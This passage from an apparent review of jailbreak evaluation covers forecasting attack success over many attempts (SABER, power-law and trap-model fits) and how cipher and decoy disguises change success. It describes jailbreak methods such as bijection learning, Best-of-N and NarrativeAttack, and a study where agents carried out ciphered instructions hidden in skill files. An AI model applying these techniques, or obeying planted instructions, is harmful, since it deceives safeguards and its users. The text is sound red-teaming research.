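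Even with this baseline, the result depends on whether the budget is measured in responses or computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain repetition reached a success rate of 46% with 50 responses and 65% with 1,000. A variant of GCG that tries to make the model's first word less predictable reached 84% with only 50 responses, so optimising the prompts helped more than sampling 20 times as many responses. But if its steps take as much computation as ordinary GCG steps, its 250 steps would take as much as about 23,000 responses. Beyer and colleagues stopped repeating at 1,000, so it is unknown whether repetition would have caught up given the same computation.

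## Can success after many attempts be predicted from a few?

Attackers can often make more attempts than evaluators. Testing 200 requests with 10,000 attempts each means generating and judging two million responses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use perhaps 100 attempts per request to estimate what 1,000 or 10,000 would achieve. The answer depends heavily on how much the requests differ from one another.

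### Two models with the same one-attempt rate

For a single request, k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p differs between requests, the attack success rate is the average of these probabilities:

ASR@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

Here E is the average over requests. Suppose every request has p = 1% on model A. On model B, a tenth of the requests have p = 10% and the rest have p = 0.

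| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Model B | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who knew only the one-attempt rate couldn't tell these models apart. Putting the average p of 1% into the formula for a single request gives 63% at 100 attempts, which is right for A but far too high for B. This shortcut never underestimates the success rate, because the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its average over different values of p is at least as large as its value at the average p.

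The evaluator can tell the models apart by recording which requests the successes came from. With 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, each model yields about 100 successes, but A's are spread across about 63 requests and B's across ten.

### Reusing stored attempts

Suppose an evaluator has stored n attempts on a request, and c of them succeeded. For any k up to n, the estimated chance that k attempts include at least one success is

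1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With n = 100, c = 2 and k = 10, the fraction is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 81%, so the estimate is 19%. Averaging the estimates over all requests gives ASR@k. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced this formula in 2021 to score models that write code. Because the formula uses every stored attempt, it gives a much smoother curve of success rate against budget than a single run taken in its original order does.

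The evaluator has to make all n attempts even after one succeeds. If testing stops at the first success, each broken request has exactly one success, on its last attempt, and the formula overestimates the success rate at small k. For a request with p = 1%, the formula would estimate a one-attempt rate of about 4.7% on average.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula also stops working when k is larger than n, since 1,000 attempts can't be chosen from a stored 100. More processing won't help, because the stored attempts don't contain enough information. A request that failed 100 times might have p = 0 and never break, or it might have p = 0.1%, which gives it a 90% chance of failing 100 times but a 63% chance of breaking within 1,000.

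To go further, an evaluator has to assume something about the values of p that are too small to measure.

### Best-of-N and its straight line

Hughes and colleagues made the first well-known forecasts of this kind in December 2024 with their Best-of-N attack, which repeatedly changes a request's text at random. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. After 10,000 attempts, the attack success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and about 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Between 53% and 71% of the successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

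When the researchers plotted −log ASR against the number of attempts N, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line for most models. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

−log ASR@N = a · N^(−b)

The exponent b sets how fast the attack's success rate rises with more attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the published success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 has a b of about 0.28. The curve gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and would give 88% at 100,000.

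Hughes and colleagues fitted such lines to the first 1,000 attempts and extended them to 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts missed the final rate by 4.4 points on average. The team also ran similar attacks with images and speech, forecasting up to 7,200 attempts. The average error over all three kinds was 4.6 points. The forecasts were accurate for models with low final rates but consistently too low for models with high ones. One possible reason is that the team estimated the curves by resampling runs that had stopped at the first success, which raises the early part of a curve and makes it look flatter than it is.

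Kazdan and colleagues have other objections to fitting a line this way. Ordinary line fitting assumes the points are independent, but all the points on the curve come from the same attempts. Some points are also much more precise than others. And the slope may change at larger budgets, which an evaluator with few attempts can't see. In their tests, the fitted lines often forecast success rates above 100%.

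### Where a power law can come from

The straight line was surprising because the failure rate for a single request should fall exponentially, much faster than a power law. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that the failure rate for each request did fall exponentially, even though the average over requests didn't.

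Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the difference to the mix of easy and hard requests. The easy ones break early, so the requests that remain are increasingly hard and progress slows. The researchers proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). In the Best-of-N results, Llama 3 8B had departed from the straight line by breaking faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to it broke within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the attack.

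The Beta distribution, a standard way to describe quantities between 0 and 1, has the right shape near zero. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where α and β are positive numbers that set its shape and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k:

1 − ASR@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

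The second step works because multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises β by k. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to all positive numbers, the result is

1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

For large k, the second bracket is close to k^(−α), so the unbroken share falls as a power law with exponent α. The requests still unbroken after k attempts are roughly those with p below 1/k, and a Beta distribution puts a share of requests roughly proportional to (1/k)^α in that range.

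The simplest case is α = β = 1, in which p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The unbroken share after k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1), which is just under 1% after 100 attempts. Ten times as many attempts cut this share to about a tenth, but with α = 0.3 they only halve it.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method called SABER. The evaluator makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The measured rate at n then serves as the starting point:

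1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

If an attack breaks 75% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the unbroken share falls from 25% to 11% by 1,000 attempts, so the forecast success rate is 89%.

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, for 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. The three attacks were Best-of-N's text changes, ADV-LLM (a model trained to write strings to append to the request) and Jailbreak-R1 (a model trained to rewrite requests). They drew 100 attempts per request at random, used them to forecast ASR@1000, and compared the forecast with the rate measured from all the attempts. They also tried a simpler forecast that treats each request's observed success rate, c/n, as its true p.

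| Attack | Target | Judge | Measured ASR@1000 | Simple forecast | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text changes | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Over all 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 points and the simple forecast's was 12.04. The simple forecast does badly because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's worst error was six points, in the second row.

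The fitted α also explains why the ranking of two attacks can reverse as attempts increase. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM has the higher one-attempt success rate, but the text changes overtake it at 15 attempts. Under the HarmBench classifier, α is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the text changes. Ten times as many attempts therefore remove about 31% of the remaining failures for ADV-LLM and 57% for the text changes.

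Evaluators can use the formula to estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, SABER forecast that the text changes would need 466 attempts to break 95% of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B, and the true number was 484. For Jailbreak-R1 on the same model, it forecast 382, and the true number was 320. When α is small, a small error in it changes the forecast a lot, because halving the share of unbroken requests takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or 76 times as many at α = 0.16 and 102 times as many at α = 0.15.

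SABER depends on p roughly following a Beta distribution across requests. This assumption passed the researchers' statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the result was borderline or there were more requests with p near 0 or 1 than a Beta distribution allows. Requests with p = 0 are a particular problem because under a Beta distribution every request breaks eventually, so the forecast always climbs towards 100%. Feng and colleagues show how to add a share of unbreakable requests, π, which makes the curve level off at 1 − π. But 100 attempts can't distinguish a request with p = 0 from one with p = 0.01%, so estimating π again requires an assumption about how the smallest values of p are distributed.

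The researchers didn't test the most expensive frontier models, and forecasting is hardest when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 100 attempts on each of 159 requests all fail. At 95% confidence, the average p (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) is then below about 0.019%. If every request had that p, 10,000 attempts on each would break 85% of them, but the 15,900 failures are also consistent with every p being zero, in which case no request would break.

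Giving more of the attempts to hard requests can improve a forecast. Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution to success counts, but they always give the next attempt to a request with the fewest successes so far. The success rate at a large budget depends mainly on the hard requests, so it matters little whether an easy one succeeds on 25% or 75% of attempts. In their simulations, this method helped most when a few very hard requests were mixed with many easy ones.

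### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law isn't really there. The paper, from September 2026, borrows from the physics of glass, where "trap models" describe a particle that sits in a valley until random motion carries it over a barrier. In Biroli's version, the model's safe responses are the valley, and an attempt on a request succeeds with probability

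p = e^(−(b + h/T))

capped at 1. Here b is the request's own barrier, h is an extra barrier that depends on how the attacker randomly changed the prompt, and T is the temperature at which the target generates text. Each new random change draws a new h. Averaging over these changes gives a single p for each request, and across requests −log p roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

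This makes extremely small values of p rarer than under any Beta distribution. The hardest requests therefore take fewer attempts to jailbreak, and the exponent keeps rising as the attacker makes more attempts.

Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using requests from AdvBench. He ran 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on the two main targets, which were versions of Qwen2.5. The table shows the exponent measured at different points on the curve for the 7-billion-parameter version, with two judges. These were Granite Guardian, a small safety model, and the stricter HarmBench classifier.

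| Judge | 30 attempts | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

A power law would give the same exponent in every column. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent is about α · k/(k + β) after k attempts, so it rises at first but levels off once k is much larger than β. In SABER's fits β was never above about 16, so the exponent should have been nearly constant by 300 attempts. Here it rose by another 41% under one judge and 76% under the other.

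Biroli also compared forecasts of the unbroken share between 100 and 10,000 attempts. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast was wrong. A factor of 1 would be perfect, and a factor of 2 means the forecast was double or half the true share.

| Target | Judge | Trap model | Beta fit | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.6 | about 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench classifier | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
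| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench classifier | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

These errors conflict less with SABER's good results than they seem to. When 1% of requests remain unbroken, forecasting that share wrong by a factor of two changes the predicted attack success rate by at most one percentage point. SABER also forecast results for ten times the sampled number of attempts, while Biroli went up to a hundred times. On the smaller Qwen model under Granite Guardian, the Beta fit and the trap model were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

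Biroli also used a lot of data to get the trap model's advantage. He fitted the model to 300 responses for each of 100 random changes, or 30,000 responses per request, three times the 10,000 attempts he then forecast. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the method hasn't yet reduced the number of responses an evaluator needs. Most of his attacks also required access to the model's weights, because they added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The trap model also fits Best-of-N's text changes, but he checked this only up to 100 changes per request.

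If the exponent rises with the number of attempts, forecasts that hold it fixed should underestimate ASR. Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both report mostly underestimates, which is consistent with a rising exponent. For example, suppose 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts. With a fixed exponent of 0.3, 5% would remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, for an ASR of 95%. If the exponent instead rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over that range, only 1.3% would remain, for an ASR of 98.7%.

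### Does the curve turn exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a more dramatic change. They added strings found by GCG or AutoDAN to harmful requests and sampled many responses to each. Without such a string, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power law. With one, it could fall much faster on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B:

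1 − ASR@k ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

C and ν describe the power law, and μ sets the strength of the exponential part. A stronger GPT model still followed the power law under the attack.

In their explanation, μ is above zero when every request has at least some minimum chance, p_min, of an unsafe response, so that e^(−μ) = 1 − p_min. If p_min is 1%, the exponential factor is 0.90 after ten attempts, which is hard to notice, and 0.00004 after 1,000. A weak attack leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, so p_min is effectively zero and only the power law remains. A strong attack raises the chance for every request, so p_min is above zero.

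Biroli replies that any finite test set has a hardest request, with some per-attempt success probability p. After more than about 1/p attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from that request, and the chance that every attempt on a single request fails always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. An evaluator would therefore see the curve bend even if p had no minimum across the wider population of harmful requests.

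Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed the trap model's curve until its hardest request determined the curve, which happened later in larger subsets, as expected from a finite test set. But Biroli used random noise on Qwen models, while Halder and colleagues used optimised strings, mostly on Llama and OLMo models. He describes the reported crossover as consistent with a finite test set, so a strong attack could still create a minimum.

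Judge errors can also create a bend in the curve. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of a model's refusals, no request can have a measured p below 1%. On the smaller Qwen model, Granite Guardian's verdicts made the curve bend at about 100 attempts. Biroli checked a sample of responses by hand. On the 20 hardest requests, only two of the 97 responses that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful, so the bend came largely from false alarms. With the HarmBench classifier, the trap model predicts a bend at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment. Halder and colleagues used a single model judge, Mistral-7B, so their results could have the same problem.

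More requests would help settle both disputes. If the bend moves to larger budgets as evaluators add requests, it comes from the test set, and if it stays in place, the minimum is real. The choice between a fixed and a rising exponent depends on the last few per cent of requests, and 1% is fewer than two requests in a 159-request test set but 20 in a set of 2,000. Making 10,000 attempts on each of the 2,000 would take 20 million responses, but an evaluator can stop working on a request once an attempt succeeds. If that happens within the first 100 attempts for 90% of requests, the total is at most 2.2 million. The test would need to use ordinary text attacks on current models, and people would need to check the successes on the hardest requests.

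### Are the attempts really different?

All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success, p. Kazdan and colleagues therefore exclude attacks that learn from earlier responses, such as PAIR. An evaluator could still forecast the result of many PAIR runs by treating each complete run as one attempt, as long as every run starts from scratch.

Repeating one prompt can succeed less often than changing the prompt on each attempt. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they worked only about 20% of the time, so both the wording and the randomness of the response matter. Suppose half of all random changes to a request give a prompt that works 20% of the time, and the other half give one that never works. Ten different prompts, each tried once, then succeed at least once 65% of the time. One prompt tried ten times does so only 45%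 of the time, because half of the time that prompt can never work. Biroli proves that making a new random change for each attempt is never less likely to succeed than using one change for the same number of attempts.

In the extreme case, all the attempts are copies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in its own experiment in July 2026. One attack always produced the same prompt for a given request, and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The 100 responses per request differed only through tiny numerical variations in the server's processing. Inspecting the responses did not reveal the problem, because each one was a real response from the model.

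The stored-attempts formula still gives an estimate for such data, but that estimate makes a model look much safer than it is. If a request has p = 10% and all 100 attempts copy the first, the evaluator will see either 100 successes or none. The estimate of ASR@100 then averages 10%, even though at least one of 100 independent attempts would almost always succeed.

Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and reran everything. They also recommend counting the distinct responses among each request's N attempts, taking the median over all requests, and dividing it by N. A result near 1 means the responses at least differ, while one near 1/N means they are copies. In their main results from the rerun, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

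A low number doesn't always mean a mistake. An effective filter also produces many identical responses, because it usually returns the same standard refusal whenever it blocks a prompt. The researchers therefore treat a low number as a warning to investigate.

A high number of distinct responses isn't proof of independence either, since two responses can differ by one word. The number of distinct prompts can be equally misleading. Zhang and colleagues compared paraphrases with random character changes, using about the same number of distinct prompts per request. The paraphrases got through one filter on 26 fewer requests out of 100 than the character changes did, and through another on 33 more. The value of an extra attempt depends on whether it changes something that the particular safeguard responds to, which a count of distinct texts can't measure.

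## Does making an attack harder make it more effective?

In the earlier example of a request disguised at three levels, the attack worked best at the middle one, where the model could still decode the request but refused less often. Real attacks that hide requests in codes or puzzles may behave the same way. (In the Tulu 3 results above, success also changed direction, but there the attack stayed the same and the model's training changed.)

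### Decoding and complying

Let u(d) be the probability that the model decodes a request at difficulty level d, and c(d) the probability that it complies once it has decoded it. An attempt succeeds only if both happen:

success(d) = u(d) × c(d)

As difficulty rises, u falls, and c often rises because the model is less likely to recognise the request as harmful. This hypothetical example has four levels:

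| Level | Decodes (u) | Complies if decoded (c) | Succeeds | Fails to decode | Decodes but refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 5% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85% | 40% | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 | 25% | 80% | 20% | 75% | 5% |

A harder level raises success only if c grows by a larger factor than u shrinks. From level 2 to level 3, c rises by a factor of 1.75 and u falls to 0.71 of its level 2 value, so success rises by a factor of 1.24. From level 3 to level 4, c rises by a factor of 1.14 and u falls to 0.42 of its level 3 value, so success halves.

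The last two columns show why attacks failed. At level 1 nearly all failures are refusals, and at level 4 nearly all are failures to decode. Refusals call for a harder disguise and decoding failures for an easier one, but an evaluator who records only successes can't tell them apart.

Under this formula, the most effective level can also be the hardest or the easiest. Suppose a more capable model decodes the four levels 99%, 98%, 95% and 85% of the time, with the same values of c. Its success rates are 10%, 39%, 67% and 68%, so the hardest level is the most effective. If c didn't rise with difficulty, the easiest level would always have the highest success rate.

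### Bijection learning in 2024

The best-known evidence that attacks work best at medium difficulty comes from *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, October 2024), which is by a different team from the one behind Generation Exploitation. The paper describes an attack that uses examples to teach the model a randomly generated code, then writes the harmful request in that code. Each attempt uses a new code, so the attacker never runs out of prompts.

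The attack has numerical difficulty settings. One is "dispersion", the number of letters the code changes, from 0 (ordinary English) to 26. The attacker can also replace letters with numbers instead of other letters, and make the numbers longer. To check that these settings make the task harder, the researchers gave models a coded version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores fell steadily as dispersion and code length rose.

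They then varied the dispersion on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small commercial models, with six attempts on each of 35 requests. The attack succeeded most often at middling values. At low dispersion, the models understood the code and mostly refused. As dispersion rose, refusals fell to zero, but the models gave more incoherent or empty answers until the attack stopped working.

The main results on HarmBench's 320 test requests used a different setting and budget for each model:

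| Model | Letters changed | Replaced with | Attempts per request | ASR | ASR, 11 older encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | Letters | 20 | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | Numbers | 20 | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | Numbers | 20 | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | Letters | 36 | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | Letters | 40 | 59.1% | 28.1% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that stronger models are most vulnerable at harder settings. The Claude models fit this conclusion, since the two stronger ones got the harder number codes. The two GPT models don't show this pattern here, because they shared a setting and the stronger one was slightly harder to break.

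The researchers set each model's budget at the point where its success-budget curve flattened. This roughly shows the most the attack can achieve on each model, but the rates come from different budgets. The difference doesn't affect the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's rate after 20 attempts can't be higher than its 59.1% after 40. Bijection learning's lead over the older encodings is less certain. The older encodings had 11 attempts in total, one for each encoding, while bijection learning had 20 to 40, and repeated attempts more than doubled its one-attempt rate on every model.

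Google's Gemini models were an exception, because success against them kept rising as the code got easier. In the formula, each step towards plain English improved decoding more than it reduced compliance.

### What newer models show

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, reran bijection learning on three small open models. They tested every combination of six dispersions and six numbers of teaching examples, taking one response per request at each of the 36 settings. The table shows, for each dispersion, the share of 100 HarmBench requests that succeeded in at least one of the six attempts.

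| Letters changed | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 83% | 31% |
| 8 | 42% | 12% | 16% |
| 13 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The easiest setting is the most effective on all three models, but it changes no letters, so the request isn't disguised. These models probably can't learn the codes well enough for a harder setting to work better. The result is weak evidence about larger models, and it doesn't replicate the 2024 finding.

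Maple and colleagues instead argue that papers should report the success rates of the best single setting, the average setting and all settings combined, because the best one can be far from typical and can still miss requests that others break. On Mistral-7B, these rates were 81%, 16% and 100%. But the combined rate allows 36 attempts per request instead of one, so part of its lead over the best setting comes from the extra attempts. The six undisguised settings together reached 95%, and the 30 attempts with a real code added only five requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the undisguised settings succeeded on 31 requests, and the real codes added 12.

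*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that recent commercial models refused coded requests below a difficulty threshold that varied by model, while older and smaller models produced gibberish. This fits the formula, but the rates are based on five responses per setting, with the models' reasoning switched off.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, come closest to measuring the two factors separately. They taught models a simple letter substitution, then gave them harmless test questions and harmful requests written in that code. Scores on the harmless questions show how well a model can read the code. Gemini 3 Flash scored within about seven points of its normal results on three harmless tests, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3%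 to 43.0%. For Claude 4 Sonnet the rate rose from 0% to 12%. On this side of the peak, models can still decode the text almost fully, and the rise in harmful answers comes from greater compliance.

GPT-4.1 mini shows the opposite problem. Before any training on the code, it scored zero on the harmless questions and gave no harmful answers, because it couldn't read the requests. An evaluator who looked only at the harmful answers would have called it perfectly safe.

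To reach the other side of the peak, Li and colleagues added random errors to the coded text. They had trained Llama 3 8B to read the code, and they compared its harmful answers with its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Error level | Maths score, characters deleted | Harmful answers, characters deleted | Maths score, characters inserted | Harmful answers, characters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
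| 5% | 62% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| 10% | 52% | 54% | 55% | 67% |
| 20% | 19% | 18% | 10% | 61% |
| 40% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 36% |

With deletions, harmful answers disappear as the model becomes unable to read the text. With insertions, the model still gives harmful answers to 36% of requests when it can no longer solve any of the maths problems. The model can decode part of a text without decoding all of it. Misreading one number makes it get a maths problem wrong, but a few recognisable words may reveal what a harmful request is about. The score on harmless questions is therefore only a rough proxy for u.

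### Why compliance might rise

Huang and colleagues suggest that a difficult code overloads the model, because translating it takes up computation that the model would otherwise use to check whether the request is harmful. The older explanation is that safety training covers mostly ordinary language and doesn't carry over to text in another form, even when the model understands it.

Li and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better. They chose codes that were meant to be simple, and compliance still rose sharply. In one experiment, they used only harmless examples to train Llama 3 8B to read a code. Afterwards, the model answered 1.7% of harmful requests written in plain English and 40.3% of those written in code. These results don't rule out overload, since even a simple code takes some effort to read.

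If overload causes models to comply, compliance at a given difficulty should fall again as models get better at decoding, and attackers will need increasingly difficult codes. If the cause is a gap in training, a developer could close it by training on coded requests, at least for the kinds of code included in the training.

Models are getting better at decoding. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Claude models on science questions inside 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not, and in the conversations they checked, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). This is evidence only about u, because the questions measured ability, not refusal.

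The recent evidence on compliance is more favourable to developers. The ready-made disguises that Franco tried almost never worked on Opus 4.8, and they succeeded in 0.04% of attempts on Fable 5. Both models can probably read a common cipher, so c was probably close to zero for these disguises.

### When a second layer backfires

The evidence that extra layers of disguise make an attack more effective is poor. *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2026) reports very little change in success when the extra layers are removed from its attack. Without them, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B were slightly harder to break, and gpt-oss-20b was easier. The paper conjectures that extra layers make decoding harder and divert the model from safety checks, but also make it write out more reasoning steps, any of which might trigger those checks. If so, c could fall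 as difficulty rises.

That seems to have happened in a test of prompt injection. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) hid ciphered instructions in files that AI agents read, and measured separately how often the agents recovered the full instruction and how often they then carried it out.

| Model | Recovered, one layer | Carried out, one layer | Recovered, two layers | Carried out, two layers |
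|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 36 | 16 (44%) | 131 | 41 (31%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 7 (33%) | 86 | 9 (10%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84 | 28 (33%) | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77 | 2 (3%) | 0 | none |

The percentages are shares of the recovered instructions. Adding a second layer lowered these percentages for every model in the table that recovered any instructions, so c fell. The two GPT models recovered far more instructions with two layers than with one, which more than made up for the lower c. The Claude models recovered fewer, and the attack almost stopped working on them. Of the eight models in the study, the second layer raised the attack success rate for three and lowered it for five.

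A level that looks harder to the attacker may therefore not be harder for the model. Before plotting attack success against difficulty, evaluators should check the order of their levels by measuring how well the model decodes each one, as Huang and colleagues did with MMLU.

*Poisoned Skills* (2026), which also planted instructions in agent files, found that obfuscation did not make attacks more effective overall across seven models. But one kind, based on how words sound, widened the gap between the most and least vulnerable models from about 55 percentage points to 69. The average can therefore stay the same while some models become more vulnerable and others less.

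### NarrativeAttack's four levels

*STaR-Attack* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), renamed NarrativeAttack in a 2026 revision, adjusts its difficulty to the model during the attack. It targets models that can both generate and interpret images. It builds a story in pictures, hides the harmful request among harmless decoy questions, and asks the model to answer the question that fits the story. More decoys make that question harder to find.

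There are four levels, with 0, 1, 3 and 7 decoys. The attack starts without decoys. If a judge model, Llama Guard 4, rates the response as safe, the attack moves up a level and tries again. Guo and colleagues compared this adaptive version with attacks that stayed at a single level, on two open models:

| Model | Test set | 0 decoys | 1 decoy | 3 decoys | 7 decoys | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
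| Janus-Pro | HarmBench | 82.50% | 57.25% | 49.50% | 44.25% | 90.25% |
| Janus-Pro | AdvBench | 89.79% | 58.00% | 45.47% | 36.99% | 92.68% |
| BAGEL | HarmBench | 76.75% | 79.00% | 76.75% | 72.00% | 88.75% |
| BAGEL | AdvBench | 66.28% | 81.00% | 80.15% | 76.00% | 89.60% |

The attack's success rate against Janus-Pro falls at every step. Against BAGEL, it rises with the first decoy, by 15 points on AdvBench but only two on HarmBench, and then declines slowly. The most effective difficulty level therefore differs between the two models.

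The 2026 revision shows why by sorting the failures at the highest difficulty level. A "wrong question" failure means the model answered a decoy, which corresponds to a failure to decode, while a "safe response" failure means it found the harmful question but gave a harmless answer.

| Model | Test set | Failures among requests that reached 7 decoys | Wrong question | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
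| Janus-Pro | AdvBench | 30 of 30 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Janus-Pro | HarmBench | 44 of 44 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| BAGEL | AdvBench | 42 of 46 | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| BAGEL | HarmBench | 39 of 41 | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AdvBench | 28 of 39 | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HarmBench | 35 of 40 | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AdvBench | 62 of 64 | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HarmBench | 46 of 46 | 54.3% | 45.7% |

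These counts don't exactly match the revision's headline rates. For example, Janus-Pro's 44 failures on HarmBench's 400 requests imply a success rate of 89.0%, but the paper reports 91.25%. The discrepancy doesn't matter much because the pattern is so strong. Janus-Pro nearly always failed because it lost track of the question, while BAGEL and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly failed because they kept the answer safe.

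The top level also added few successful attacks. Over both test sets and all four models, 350 requests reached it and 24 succeeded. A low rate is expected because these requests had already failed at the easier levels, but for Janus-Pro none of the 74 requests succeeded.

One reason may be that the attack only makes the task harder. When Janus-Pro answers a decoy, Llama Guard 4 correctly rates the answer as safe, and the attack then adds more decoys, even though a model that has lost track of the harmful question needs fewer. An attack that checked which question the model had answered could add or remove decoys as needed.

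### More attempts or better difficulty?

The adaptive version has the higher rates in the last column, which Guo and colleagues credit to its dynamic difficulty. But it also gets another attempt each time it fails, while a fixed level gets only one, so it would probably have done better even if the difficulty had never changed.

The four hypothetical levels at the start of this section show how large this effect can be. Suppose that attempts are independent and the attacker tries each level once. The chance of at least one success is

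1 − (0.905 × 0.66 × 0.58 × 0.80) = 72%

Four attempts at level 3, the best level, succeed 1 − 0.58⁴ = 89% of the time. Moving through the levels with the same number of attempts succeeds 72% of the time, which is 17 points worse. Changing the difficulty appears to add 30 points only when compared with a single attempt at level 3, which succeeds 42% of the time. If the attacker stops at the first success, moving through the levels also takes longer, with an average of 2.8 attempts compared with 2.1 at level 3.

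Guo and colleagues' results don't include repeated attempts at a fixed level, but we can calculate how often repeats would have to succeed to match the adaptive attack. On HarmBench, one attempt at the best level for BAGEL fails on 21% of requests, and the adaptive version fails on 11.25%. Three more attempts at the best level would close that gap if each had about a 19% chance of succeeding on a request that failed the first time. The required chance is 18% for BAGEL on AdvBench and for Janus-Pro on HarmBench, and 10% for Janus-Pro on AdvBench. These rates are low compared with the 79% to 90% of all requests on which the same levels succeed at the first attempt, although requests that fail once are harder than average.

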